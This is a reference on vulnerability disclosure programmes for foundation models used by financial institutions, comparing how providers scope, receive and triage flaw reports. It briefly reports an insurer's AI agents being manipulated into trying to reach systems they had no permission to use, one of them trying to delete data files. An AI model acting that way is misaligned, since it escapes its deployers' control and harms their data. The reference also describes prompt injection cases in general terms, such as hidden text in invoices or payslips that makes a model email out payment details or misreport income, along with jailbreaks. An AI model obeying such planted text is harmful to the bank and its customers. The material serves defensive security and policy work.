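# Vulnerability disclosure programmes for foundation models used by financial institutions

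## How a disclosure programme works, and why a bank depends on its model provider's

A vulnerability disclosure programme is a company's published policy and process for receiving, answering and resolving outsiders' reports of security weaknesses. Software companies have long run such programmes. Developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models that underlie many products, now run them too, and their customers include banks, insurers and other financial institutions. A bank that uses a foundation model to summarise loan files or draft replies to customers usually relies on a model that another company trained and can change. If an outsider finds a weakness in that model, the bank's exposure depends largely on how that company handles the report.

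A vulnerability is a weakness that someone can exploit to break a system's security. AI researchers often prefer the broader term "flaw". *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 12 systems for reporting AI problems, defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of a safety, security or other policy, with or without an attacker. It defines an incident as an event that has already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. For example, a model that can be tricked into leaking customer data has a flaw, and an actual leak is an incident. Providers and researchers disagree about which model flaws a disclosure programme should accept, but the process for handling accepted reports is fairly well settled.

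### One report, from discovery to publication

Suppose a security researcher notices that a line of white text hidden in a PDF makes a model ignore a user's request for a summary and send parts of the conversation to an outside address. This is prompt injection, in which text in a model's input makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. A bank uses the same model to read documents that loan applicants upload. The bank has never heard of the researcher, who doesn't know the bank's system exists.

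The usual account of what should happen next comes from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled such cases for years. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, covers coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), the practice of telling the provider first and publishing after a fix or an agreed date. It describes five main roles. The finder identifies the weakness and the reporter notifies the vendor; these are often the same person, here the researcher. The vendor is the model provider. The deployer, which must apply a fix or take some other protective step, is the bank. A coordinator, such as CERT/CC, helps when the others cannot manage alone.

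After finding an attack, the researcher writes it up and sends it through the provider's form or address. The provider acknowledges the report before assessing whether it is right. In triage, the provider's staff try to reproduce the problem and decide how urgent it is. CERT/CC warns that some reports leave out what a vendor needs to reproduce the problem, that others describe problems the vendor already knows about, and that a development team rarely has time to take up every valid report when it arrives. Model developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the reporter accessed it and where the reporter was located, yet most reporting systems collect only the model's name or leave the rest to free text. The hidden-text attack, for example, might work on the provider's website and fail elsewhere, because the model is used with different instructions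 and tools there.

If the report is valid, the provider works on remediation, which removes the flaw, or mitigation, which makes exploiting it less likely or less harmful. Retraining the model so that it no longer obeys hidden text would be remediation, if it worked. Stopping the model from sending anything to unfamiliar addresses would be mitigation, because the hidden text would still fool the model but the data would not be sent. In CERT/CC's scheme, the reporter then confirms the fix. The provider tells its customers and publishes an advisory, a notice that describes the flaw, who is affected and what they should do. The researcher may also publish.

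A bank enters the disclosure process late. In CERT/CC's table of who does what at each stage, the deployer, here the bank, has no part in discovery, reporting or validation; it receives the advisory, decides which fixes to apply first, and applies them. Deployers are told late because announcing a problem without a remedy can give attackers the advantage, and a secret is more likely to leak the more parties share it and the longer they must keep it. But if one person can find a weakness, so can another, and the bank remains exposed while the first person's report waits in a queue. CERT/CC considers evidence that someone is already exploiting the weakness a strong reason to disclose it sooner.

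A coordinator is useful when a researcher gets no answer from a vendor, when the two disagree, or when one weakness affects many companies. The last case is common with models, since the same technique often works on several of them. Eight of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues compared do some coordinating across organisations, but recipients do not pass reports on by default, so the researcher has to notify each company separately. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, asks researchers to do this. If a researcher reports a weakness to only one of a bank's two model providers, the bank could receive a quick warning from that provider and none from the other.

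### Contacts, programmes and bounties

Companies that invite vulnerability reports commit themselves to very different degrees. A security contact tells a finder where to write but binds the company to nothing. A disclosure programme adds published rules on which systems a finder may test, how to report, and what the company will do in return. A bug bounty is a disclosure programme that pays for valid reports, usually with conditions. Anthropic's bounty terms support researchers' right to publish, but ask them not to tell any third party about a vulnerability until they have Anthropic's written confirmation. OpenAI takes vulnerability reports through a bounty and has a separate encrypted channel for security incidents, where the sender must share the information unconditionally. A bounty may well bring in more reports, but it gives a bank no right to hear about them.

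Two standards published jointly by the international bodies ISO and IEC underlie these arrangements. ISO/IEC 29147 covers disclosure, meaning the company's dealings with the outside world. It gives guidelines on receiving reports and publishing remediation information, with sample policies and messages (ISO/IEC, 2018). ISO/IEC 30111 covers handling, the work inside the company between those two steps, and sets out requirements and recommendations for processing and remediating reported vulnerabilities (ISO/IEC, 2019). For the hidden-text attack, 29147 applies to the reporting form and the advisory, and 30111 to the triage and the fix.

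ISO/IEC 29147 applies to vendors "who choose to practice vulnerability disclosure", so by itself it doesn't oblige anyone to do so. Both it and ISO/IEC 30111 are under revision. ISO/IEC registered the new edition of 29147 in October 2025. A working draft of 30111 widens the intended readership from vendors to anyone who handles vulnerabilities, which would include banks more naturally than the current text does.

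### Flaws in models, and flaws that models find

Most financial newspaper coverage of AI and vulnerabilities in 2026 was about models that find weaknesses in other people's software, rather than weaknesses in the models themselves. At the end of August, Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, warned G20 ministers in a letter about cyber risk from the most advanced models. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) reported the letter alongside security agencies' assessment that AI could make it faster and cheaper to find and exploit vulnerabilities, though nobody had yet seen widespread exploitation of the newly disclosed ones. Much of the concern centred on Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding vulnerabilities. *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings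 beyond the programme* (The Next Web) reported that the Federal Reserve, the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were among the authorities jointly monitoring the matter.

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities it found in 680 open-source projects, and knew of patches for 629 of those vulnerabilities, about one in eight. The projects' maintainers had to fix the flaws, but when someone reports a flaw in Claude, Anthropic is the vendor and has to fix it. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers what the company finds in others' software, and a different policy covers reports from outside researchers. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) likewise governs what OpenAI finds in third-party software.

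This reference covers inbound disclosure, in which people report flaws in a provider's own models and the services around them. The FSB's October 2026 guidance on AI adoption, as summarised in DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), includes an example of such a flaw. A large life insurer found in testing that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. Patching an open-source library would not fix that. A bank can also learn little about how a provider treats researchers who find bugs in its products from the provider's long record of finding bugs in other people's.

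### Four ways a model reaches a bank

Who can fix a model, and who first hears about a flaw, depends on how the bank gets the model. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) describes how institutions often use models through online interfaces or tools that run on cloud infrastructure, and can also store open models on their own machines. For flaw reports, it helps to distinguish four ways a bank can get a model.

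When a bank uses a model through the provider's own interface, its staff use the provider's website or its software sends requests to the model through an API. Only the provider can change the model. The finder reports a flaw directly to the provider, which therefore hears first and can fix it for every customer at once. CERT/CC observes that a cloud service provider may be both vendor and deployer, as the model provider is here. The provider therefore installs the fix, a step that customers handle themselves with ordinary software, and the bank doesn't see it happen. This is convenient, but the bank may never learn that it was exposed for, say, a month, and so never check whether anyone took data during that time. The repaired model may also respond to the bank's prompts differently from the one the bank tested.

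When the bank rents the model through a **cloud service**, the developer can alter the model, while the cloud company can repair the log-in, storage and network around it. The finder chooses which of them to tell first, and both use their policies to steer that choice. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes systems that third parties own or operate and directs finders to those parties' own programmes. This is sensible for a hole in the cloud company's storage. It is harder to tell where to report the hidden-text attack, because the weakness may lie in the model, in the tools the cloud company attached to it, or in the combination.

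The bank's contract on this route is normally with the cloud company, so news of a model flaw goes through one more step before it reaches the bank. BSI's *Cybersecurity. Multi-party coordinated vulnerability disclosure and handling* extends the two ISO/IEC standards to cases like this, and distinguishes coordinating, mitigating and dependent vendors. On a plain reading, a cloud company is a dependent vendor if it offers a model that only the model's developer can repair, and the bank depends on both companies.

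A bank may use a foundation model through a software company's product, such as a tool for investigating fraud. The model provider is then a fourth party, a supplier's supplier. The software company can change its own instructions to the model, restrict what the model can do, or switch to another model, but it usually cannot repair the model itself. A finder may report a flaw to the software company, which knows the product, or to the model provider, which may not know that the product exists. Longpre and colleagues give the coding tool Cursor, which embeds Claude, as an example of an access path that a developer needs to know about before it can fix a flaw. The bank tends to hear last. If the software company never said which model it uses, the bank could read the provider's public advisory and not realise that it applied.

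**Downloaded weights.** Some developers publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and the bank runs its own copy. The developer still hears of a flaw first if the finder reports it there, and may release a better version, but it cannot install that version on the bank's machines. It may not know that the bank has a copy, so the bank has to watch for public notices itself. Unlike on the other routes, the bank can retrain the model, put filters around it, keep an old version running or take it offline. But it may have no one it can hold to a promise. The Financial Stability Board points out that pre-trained models often come without a formal contract, and that institutions have little recourse when the open-source libraries they use contain material bugs.

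### Accountable for a model it cannot repair

On every route, the bank is responsible for the service it gives its customers. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Principles for the sound management of third-party risk* (2025), guidance written for large international banks and their supervisors, states that using outside suppliers should not diminish a bank's responsibility to meet its obligations to customers and supervisors. A customer whose loan file leaked through the hidden-text attack would complain to the bank, which would remain responsible even if it blamed the model provider.

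Yet the bank usually cannot repair the model, and on the first three routes it cannot inspect it either. Building a replacement is seldom realistic. The FSB found that high costs and a shortage of talent often leave institutions to choose between using other companies' generative models and using none. The FSB's best figures on this dependence come from a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Third parties implemented 33% of AI uses in UK financial services, up from 17% in 2022, and foundation models accounted for 17% of all uses. The three most-named model providers made up 44% of those that firms named, up from 18% in 2022. Firms rated only about 12% of their foundation-model uses as highly material, so a flaw in a model in 2024 would mostly have affected less important work. These figures are now two years old and probably understate the dependence.

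Because many banks depend on the same large model providers, a good fix at one provider protects many banks in an afternoon, but they are all exposed at once if it handles a vulnerability report badly. A single bank can do little about that, but it can ask for information and prepare its own safeguards. The Financial Stability Board's June 2026 consultation on AI practices describes institutions doing this where a vendor manages the controls and the customer has little power to return to an earlier version. These institutions contract for timely information and for compensating controls, which are safeguards that make up for what the supplier cannot assure or has not yet fixed.

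Banks ordinarily make such requests through third-party risk management, the process of selecting, contracting with, monitoring and leaving suppliers. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision divides it into five stages. In risk assessment, the bank examines the service, including what would happen if the model leaked loan files or had to be switched off. In due diligence, it examines the supplier, which makes this the natural time to read the supplier's disclosure policy. In contracting, the two sides settle what the supplier must tell the bank. For critical services, the Committee wants equivalent duties passed down to essential companies further along the supply chain, which could include the provider of the model behind a vendor's product. The fourth stage, onboarding and ongoing monitoring, lasts while the bank uses the service, and someone at the bank has to read the notices of flaws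 that arrive during it. The last stage is termination, which may be planned or forced. The stages need not run in order, since what a bank learns from an incident during monitoring can lead it to revise its original risk assessment.

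## Deciding which model flaws can be reported

The scope section of a model provider's disclosure policy, which a bank may read during due diligence, lists the systems outsiders may test and the kinds of flaw the provider accepts. For ordinary software, the list of flaws is fairly easy to write because nearly all of them let someone read, change or block access to data without permission. A model provider also has to decide how to handle reports that a model output a made-up interest rate, or that a persistent user got the model to break its rules. Most large providers exclude such reports from their main programme and direct them elsewhere.

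### What 264 vendors accept

Piao, Woods and Li (2025) conducted the first systematic survey of these policies in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. They took 264 companies from nine AI categories in the product lists of Gartner, a technology research firm. They searched for each company's disclosure policy in security.txt files (a standard place for a website's reporting instructions), on the bounty platforms HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Huntr, and on the web. They found 168 policy documents. The other 96 companies (36%) had no public reporting channel, not even an email address. About 40% of the 264 ran a bug bounty, 16% ran an unpaid disclosure programme, and 21 companies gave only a contact.

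The researchers divided each document into up to 15 standard elements, such as scope, ineligible flaws and rewards, and searched the text for AI terms. Only 48 companies, 18% of the sample, mentioned AI flaws explicitly. The researchers took 422 passages from these companies' policies. Two researchers independently coded the same 100 passages and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). One of them then coded the rest. The data run to August 2025, so they predate Google's current AI programme, OpenAI's safety bounty and Anthropic's present bounty policy.

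Piao and colleagues sort the companies into three profiles. They call 46 companies (17%) proactive because these tell researchers what to do with AI reports. Nine of the 46, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, actively encourage such reports. Another 29, including Amazon and Apple, add AI products or flaws to their existing lists, and eight, including OpenAI, direct AI reports to a separate channel that pays nothing. The largest group, 115 companies (44%), is silent about AI. The remaining 103 (39%) are labelled restrictive, which is slightly misleading because 96 of them are the companies with no channel and only seven expressly refuse AI reports.

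Companies whose policies don't mention AI may still act on reports of AI flaws. The policy for the coding tool Cursor didn't mention AI, yet the company patched a flaw that let attackers run code through a prompt injection. Model providers do better than the rest of the sample, with 48% mentioning AI flaws and only 8% lacking a reporting channel. A bank that uses a model through another company's product may therefore find that the model provider has a clear policy, while the company it pays has a vague one or none.

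The study's scope figures come from 140 places where a policy accepted or excluded a particular kind of AI flaw.

| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of a system-level security goal, such as access to another customer's data | 29 | 3 | 91% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning (planting bad training data) | 6 | 1 | 86% |
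| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreak | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (a false statement the model makes up) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These percentages are based on very few mentions. The 71% for prompt injection is 10 mentions out of 14, in a sample of 264 companies, and doesn't mean that 71% of vendors accept such reports. For hallucination, Piao and colleagues give 17% in one place and 14% in another. Their counts support 14%, or one acceptance in seven mentions; the 17% looks like one divided by the six exclusions. If a single company switched from excluding hallucination reports to accepting them, the share would double. The ordering is more trustworthy than the percentages, and it is what a bank would expect. Vendors readily accept reports of flaws that resemble ordinary security failures or threaten their own intellectual property, but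 are much less willing to accept reports of flaws in what the model writes.

### Why providers turn reports away

Vendors that explained their exclusions cited a lack of demonstrable impact (eight vendors), expected behaviour (seven), results that nobody could reproduce (five), low risk (four) and flaws that could not be patched (two). Each is a fair reason not to pay a bounty, but a bank has to ask whether the flaw could hurt it or its customers.

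Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* contain the best argument for excluding expected behaviour, which is that a risk of abuse often comes with a feature, so the company should usually keep the feature and add protections against large-scale misuse. Anthropic reasons similarly about Claude Code, its programming tool. In a mode that lets it edit files without asking, Claude Code can change a file that other software then runs, and Anthropic treats this as the responsibility of the user who switched the mode on. That is reasonable if the user understood the risk. But a developer at a bank may switch the mode on without the security team knowing, so behaviour that the provider expects can still surprise the bank. Anthropic also pays $100, at its discretion, for reports that lead it to document a security risk. The reward is small, but the documentation is quite useful to a bank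 because it can plan around a documented risk.

The argument about a flaw's impact often depends on whose session it affects. Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, explained that Google excluded jailbreaks partly because they typically affect only the user who enters them. If a bank employee gets an internal assistant to write a rude poem, the harm is slight. The harm can be greater when the bank offers the assistant to customers, because the answer appears under the bank's name and the assistant may be able to reach account data. Google (2023) applied a related test in its first AI criteria, which excluded harmful uses already possible with other tools. A fraudster could always write a fake letter from a bank, but customers are more likely to believe one that the bank's own assistant produced.

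Reproducibility is a harder problem, and providers have good reason to complain about it. Brown and Jaycox describe staff who have a well-written report and a clear video but can't reproduce the flaw. Closely related models respond differently, and a flaw may vanish and return as the company adjusts a model. Even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same input. The staff can't tell whether the report is wrong, they are testing it incorrectly, or the flaw appears about once in a hundred tries.

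An attack that works once in a hundred attempts may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. An attack that works 10% of the time would not meet the 50% success rate that OpenAI requires for reports of hijacked agents, yet someone who sent a bank 20 poisoned invoices would have an 88% chance of getting at least one through. If the attack worked 1% of the time, 300 invoices would give a 95% chance. Banks process invoices in bulk, and sending another costs almost nothing. A bank would do better to set a threshold that accounts for how often an attacker can try.

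The last objection is that nobody can patch the flaw. In the July 2024 version of its security bounty rules, OpenAI said that it did not regard model safety issues as discrete bugs its engineers could fix directly, and that they often needed substantial research. Brown and Jaycox add that a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks. Google also pays only the first person to report a flaw, a rule that is hard to apply because it is hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same. That is a reasonable concern for whoever pays the bounties, but it doesn't affect a bank's exposure. An unpatchable flaw is one of the most important for a bank to hear about, because the bank's own compensating controls may be its only protection.

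AI reports to Google led to mitigations at roughly the same rate as reports across its wider reward programme. Google received over 140 AI reports in the first year, and about one in six led a product team to make a mitigation. The four vendors that gave low risk as their reason were also making a judgment about their typical customer. GitHub accepts some AI risk to keep its product usable, but a bank with loan files in the same product could reasonably weigh that risk differently.

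### Whether the mechanism matters

Another school of thought holds that most of this sorting is unnecessary, because all that matters is which security property an attacker breaks, such as the confidentiality of customer data. Suppose one attacker steals a bank's customer list with SQL injection, an old technique that inserts commands into a database query, and another steals it by hiding instructions in a document that a model reads. The bank loses the same list either way, so on this view a vendor that already accepts reports of stolen data does not need a special AI policy.

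The scope figures give this view some support. Vendors accepted 91% of the flaws that they described by the security goal at stake, and far fewer of those they described as jailbreaks or hallucinations. The view also suits banks, whose duties to customers don't depend on how the data got out. However, many model flaws break no traditional security property. People expect the makers of a language model to stop it from improving an abusive letter, although, in Piao and colleagues' comparison, nobody expects this of a spell-checker's makers. A policy written around data theft doesn't cover this kind of misuse.

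Piao and colleagues linked about 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, to vendors in their sample. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of these incidents and misinformation another 15%, but only about 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. The database relies heavily on news coverage, which favours embarrassing answers over leaks that are quietly fixed, so these problems probably make up a smaller share of all failures. The researchers do not ask vendors to bring these problems into scope, but recommend that vendors track them through dedicated safety channels.

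A hallucination generally isn't a vulnerability, because a model can misstate a figure without an attacker. It is still a flaw if it breaks a policy, such as a bank's rule that loan summaries must be accurate. A jailbreak is always a flaw because it always breaks the provider's rules, but whether it is also a vulnerability depends on what the model can access. In a chat window with no tools or private data, a jailbreak mostly produces forbidden text. If the same trick makes an assistant open another customer's file, it has broken the system's security and is a vulnerability. Providers are therefore wrong to exclude all jailbreaks without an exception for such effects.

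### How the main policies divide the work

OpenAI runs two public bounties and a private one. Its security bounty covers ordinary vulnerabilities and rewarded 409 of them between April 2023 and late March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. The bounty's July 2024 rules excluded the content of prompts and responses unless it had a directly verifiable security impact on an in-scope service, and sent everything else about model behaviour to a separate form. In November, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT and the API could now earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and exceptional ones up to $100,000 before bonuses, but mentioned no change in which flaws qualify.

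In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a second public bounty, for abuse and safety risks that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. It covers outside text that hijacks a user's agent (a model that can take actions) and makes it leak sensitive information or do something harmful, provided the hijack works at least half the time. The bounty also covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways around its account restrictions. Jailbreaks are still excluded, but OpenAI may reward other flaws that lead directly to user harm if specific steps would fix them. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* adds that a flaw must lie in the design or implementation of an active product and that an attacker must be able to use it to cause material harm.

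Staff from both bounties triage the safety reports and can move a report from one to the other, so a researcher who picks the wrong form shouldn't lose the report. The choice may still affect the payment. The safety bounty paid at most $7,500 at launch, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, a small fraction of what the security bounty now offers. Researchers who find the attack a bank would fear most, a hijacked agent that sends out private files, therefore have a strong reason to argue that it is a security vulnerability.

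OpenAI pays for some jailbreaks through a private programme. In July 2026, it turned an earlier biology bounty into a continuing programme that offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats its whole set of biological safety questions (OpenAI, 2026). Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The programme started with GPT-5.6 and was to cover later models.

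Anthropic also has separate public and private programmes. In May 2026 it closed its unpaid disclosure programme to new reports and sent researchers to its public bounty, which covers the company's infrastructure and code. The public bounty excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and Anthropic gives a separate email address for safety issues. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is open only to accepted applicants. It pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets past Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters meant to block harmful content, and extracts detailed information about biological threats. Participants may not disclose a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it.

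These private bounties show that at least two companies consider jailbreaks worth finding when the possible harm is serious enough. They also weaken the claim that jailbreaks don't suit a bounty at all, because judges can score submissions against a fixed set of questions. But a bank gets little directly from these bounties. A technique that defeats a biology filter might also defeat the bank's own restrictions, but the confidentiality terms keep the researcher from telling the bank about it.

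Google sorts AI reports by their effects. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced its dedicated AI programme in October 2025 in *How we're securing the AI frontier*. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the programme covers, among others, attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information without the user's approval, steal model parameters or persistently manipulate a victim's AI environment. SecurityWeek lists prompt injection as out of scope, but TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* lists it as covered. The most likely explanation is that Google won't pay for an injection alone but will pay for its effect if that effect is on the list. That would be close to the view that the mechanism doesn't matter. Google directs reports about content to each product's feedback function.

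Google's rewards also depend on the product. The flagship tier includes Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace applications, while AI Studio, where developers try out models, is in the standard tier. A bank that rents Google's models through Google Cloud may come under different rules. A March 2025 version of Google's *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* covers in principle any Google Cloud product that handles reasonably sensitive user data. A finder would have to work out which Google programme applies before deciding what kind of flaw it is.

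Microsoft has published the most detailed severity scale, which it introduced to give its engineers and outside researchers a common way to discuss a report's impact (Microsoft, 2023). In the November 2024 version, Microsoft rates a prompt injection critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions as that user, without the victim doing anything. If the victim has to click on something, the rating drops to important. If the attacker can only influence what the model writes, Microsoft calls it a content-related issue and assesses it separately under its principles for responsible AI. A Microsoft guide to sorting machine-learning flaws, by Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), still referred readers to this scale in March 2026.

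Microsoft excludes reports of a model revealing its system prompt, the standing instructions from whoever set it up, even if the prompt is confidential. 0DIN, which runs a bounty for flaws in generative AI, accepts them because the instructions may reveal an organisation's plans or proprietary methods. A bank that had written its credit thresholds into the prompt would also want such leaks reported, though it would be wiser to keep the thresholds out of the prompt.

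### Four reports about one assistant

Suppose a bank has a document assistant that reads invoices, loan agreements and customers' letters, answers staff questions about them, and can send email. The bank receives four reports about it. In the first, a corporate client's confidential documents appear in answers about another client. In the second, instructions in white text on a supplier's invoice make the assistant email payment details to a stranger. In the third, a tester uses a long role-play to make the assistant write abusive messages in the tester's own session. In the fourth, the assistant gives the interest rate on a loan as 9.4% when the agreement states 4.9%.

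The table shows where each report would most likely go, depending on which company supplied the bank's model, and how the report would rate on Microsoft's scale. The last column is a judgment about this imaginary bank.

| Report | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | Microsoft's scale | For the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leaks between clients | Security bounty | AI or cloud programme | Public bounty | Important, if the model reveals confidential inputs | Critical |
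| Hidden instruction in an invoice | Safety bounty, perhaps security bounty | AI or cloud programme | Public bounty or safety email; unclear | Critical or important | Critical |
| Jailbreak in the tester's session | Model behaviour form | In-product feedback | Safety email | Content-related issue | Low for a staff tool |
| Wrong interest figure | Model behaviour form | In-product feedback | Outside the bounty; perhaps safety email | No security rating | High if anyone relies on it |

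The leak between clients is the easiest flaw to classify if the provider caused it. If the provider's servers mixed up two sessions, every policy here covers the report. But the bank may have built the search function that picks documents for the model and forgotten to check which client each document belongs to. Then the provider has nothing to fix, and the report should go to the bank. The finder sees only the wrong document on the screen, so they can't easily tell whether the provider or the bank is at fault.

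The invoice attack is harder to classify. OpenAI's safety bounty describes almost exactly this attack, but only for OpenAI's own agents, such as ChatGPT Agent. If the bank built its assistant on the API, the finder would probably have to reproduce the attack in an OpenAI product at least half the time to qualify. The attack fits Google's list, which includes leaks of sensitive information without the user's approval. Anthropic's exclusion of "model content and responses" doesn't mention prompt injection, so a finder could argue that the flaw lies in the code that let the email out, or could write to the safety address. On Microsoft's scale, the attack would be critical if the assistant processes invoices automatically, but might be only important if an employee has to open the file and click. The bank would be right to treat both cases as critical, because it loses the same payment details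 either way.

The jailbreak is the case on which the providers and the bank mostly agree. An employee who works hard to get abusive text out of a staff tool has harmed nobody else, and a bounty would attract many variations. The bank should still check whether the same role-play gets the assistant to send emails it shouldn't. If it does, the finder should file a security report that describes the emails and leaves out the abuse.

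None of the four companies offers a clear way to report the wrong interest rate through a bounty programme, and a feedback button is a poor substitute when money is at stake. On a £200,000 loan, the difference between 4.9% and 9.4% is £9,000 in a year's interest. An employee might notice the error, but if the bank used the assistant to draft letters to thousands of borrowers, it could face a large number of complaints without any attacker being involved. The provider can fairly reply that models make mistakes and that the bank should have checked the figure against its loan system. The bank needs that check regardless, but it also has reason to tell the provider, because a model that starts misreading percentages after an update will misread them for other banks too.

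This last report becomes much harder to classify if the figure is wrong because a loan applicant hid an instruction in a payslip telling the assistant to report double the real income. This is prompt injection, and the bank would call it attempted fraud. But the assistant has not leaked data or taken a privileged action. It has only written a false sentence, which Microsoft's scale classes as a content-related issue. Under OpenAI's safety bounty, the finder would have to argue that a misleading summary is a harmful action. Under Google's programme, they would have to argue that it changed the victim's data. Banks use such summaries to decide on loans, so a scale that separates security from content can give low priority to an attack aimed at a lending decision.

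## Receiving reports: the channel, legal protection and acknowledgment

Someone who discovers that a doctored payslip can fool a lending assistant has to report the flaw to a person who can act on it, and many finders never do. Longpre and colleagues learned that AI researchers were often unaware of OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting routes, or unsure which route suited which flaw, and that people post many jailbreaks on social media instead. Unless the provider's own staff find the flaw, nobody will fix it or warn the bank until an outsider's report reaches the provider.

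The first half of a disclosure policy covers how the provider receives reports and what the reporter can expect in return. The table gives a weak and a strong wording for each clause. The weak wordings resemble clauses in real policies, while most of the strong ones illustrate what a provider could promise.

| Clause | Weak wording | Strong wording |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | "Report problems through our support page." | "Use this form for any flaw, including one in a model's behaviour. We will pass it to the right team." |
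| Permitted testing | "Do nothing that could harm our systems." | "You may test these products with your own accounts and data. Stop if you see anyone else's." |
| Evidence | "Reports must be detailed." | "Give the model version, how you reached it, the steps, and how many of your attempts worked." |
| Anonymity | "Include your full name." | "You need not give a name. We will send you a code for following the case." |
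| Confidentiality | "Tell nobody until we agree in writing." | "Tell nobody for 90 days, or until we publish if that is sooner. You may warn other affected providers at once." |
| Safe harbour | "We will not sue if we decide you acted in good faith." | "We will not sue you or close your accounts unless we have evidence that you broke these rules." |
| Credit | "We may thank researchers." | "We will name you in the advisory, or use an alias, if you wish." |
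| Acknowledgment | "We will reply as soon as possible." | "A member of staff will confirm receipt within three business days." |
| Triage decision | "We will investigate promptly." | "Within ten business days we will tell you whether we reproduced the flaw and how severe we think it is." |
| Status updates | "We will write when there is news." | "We will write every 14 days until we close the case, even if nothing has changed." |
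| Appeal | "Our decisions are final." | "If you disagree, someone who did not make the first decision will review it." |

### Contact, testing and evidence

A security.txt file sits at a standard address on a company's website, so a researcher can find the right contact without searching. In June 2026 Anthropic's file listed a reporting form, a link to its disclosure policy and an expiry date of 31 December 2026. In November 2025 OpenAI's file listed its bounty page, an email address, its policy and an encryption key, but no expiry date. The internet standard for these files requires an expiry date because an abandoned contact looks the same as a working one. An older file on another OpenAI server expired in January 2024 and links to a different policy page. Both OpenAI files give the same email address, so the inconsistency is untidy but not dangerous.

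A finder with a jailbreak has a harder time knowing where to report it. Anthropic's disclosure policy, last updated in February 2025, gives one email address for jailbreaks, and the company's bounty rules of May 2026 give another. An Anthropic help page adds a form for universal jailbreaks that draw out information about biological threats. All three may well reach the same team, but an outsider can't know that. Google has separate programmes for Android, Chrome, its cloud and other products, and tells anyone in doubt to use the main one. A default like this takes a provider little effort and leaves the sorting to staff who know the products.

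The testing clause sets out what a finder may do to the provider's systems. In the July 2024 version of its bounty rules, OpenAI authorised testing that followed the rules and restricted researchers to their own accounts. They could still look for leaks between customers by opening two accounts and checking whether documents from one turned up in the other. However, a provider can only authorise tests of its own systems. Trying the hidden-text attack on a bank's public chatbot also tests the bank's system, so a bank that wants to hear about such flaws has to publish its own policy.

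Anthropic asks reporters for the type and severity of the vulnerability, its location, the steps to reproduce it, its possible impact and supporting material such as scripts or screen recordings. OpenAI's 2024 rules included a narrower requirement for anyone claiming to have escaped ChatGPT's sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which it can run code. Many people mistook running code there for a break-in, so OpenAI required these reports to include the output of one short system command and published the result that meant the reporter was still inside the sandbox. The test takes seconds and can prevent a long dispute.

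Flaws in a model's output need a different kind of proof because they may appear only some of the time. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, recommend that such reports state how often the bad output appears. Unlike a single screenshot, a figure such as "7 of 50 attempts" helps triage staff decide how many times to try to reproduce the flaw before giving up.

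The evidence and testing clauses can conflict. OpenAI told researchers who came across someone else's data to stop testing, report at once and delete all copies. That rule is right for a bank's customers, but it leaves the finder with very little proof of the most serious kind of flaw. A session identifier, a code that marks one conversation, largely solves this problem because the provider can use it to find the conversation in its own logs. Several developers asked Longpre and colleagues for a better way to collect these codes than a plain text box.

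Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, only those of Anthropic, CERT/CC and the AI Incident Database allowed anonymous reports. Anonymity matters to people such as a bank contractor who notices a leak and fears losing the job. But it makes follow-up questions difficult, and a report of an intermittent flaw often fails without them. Longpre and Appel want an interface through which an anonymous reporter can stay in touch while the provider reproduces and fixes the flaw, which a plain email address doesn't offer. Testers in Anthropic's bounty can use a pseudonym, but they must mark their traffic with their handle on the bounty platform HackerOne, which helps Anthropic tell researchers from attackers.

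### Confidentiality, safe harbour and credit

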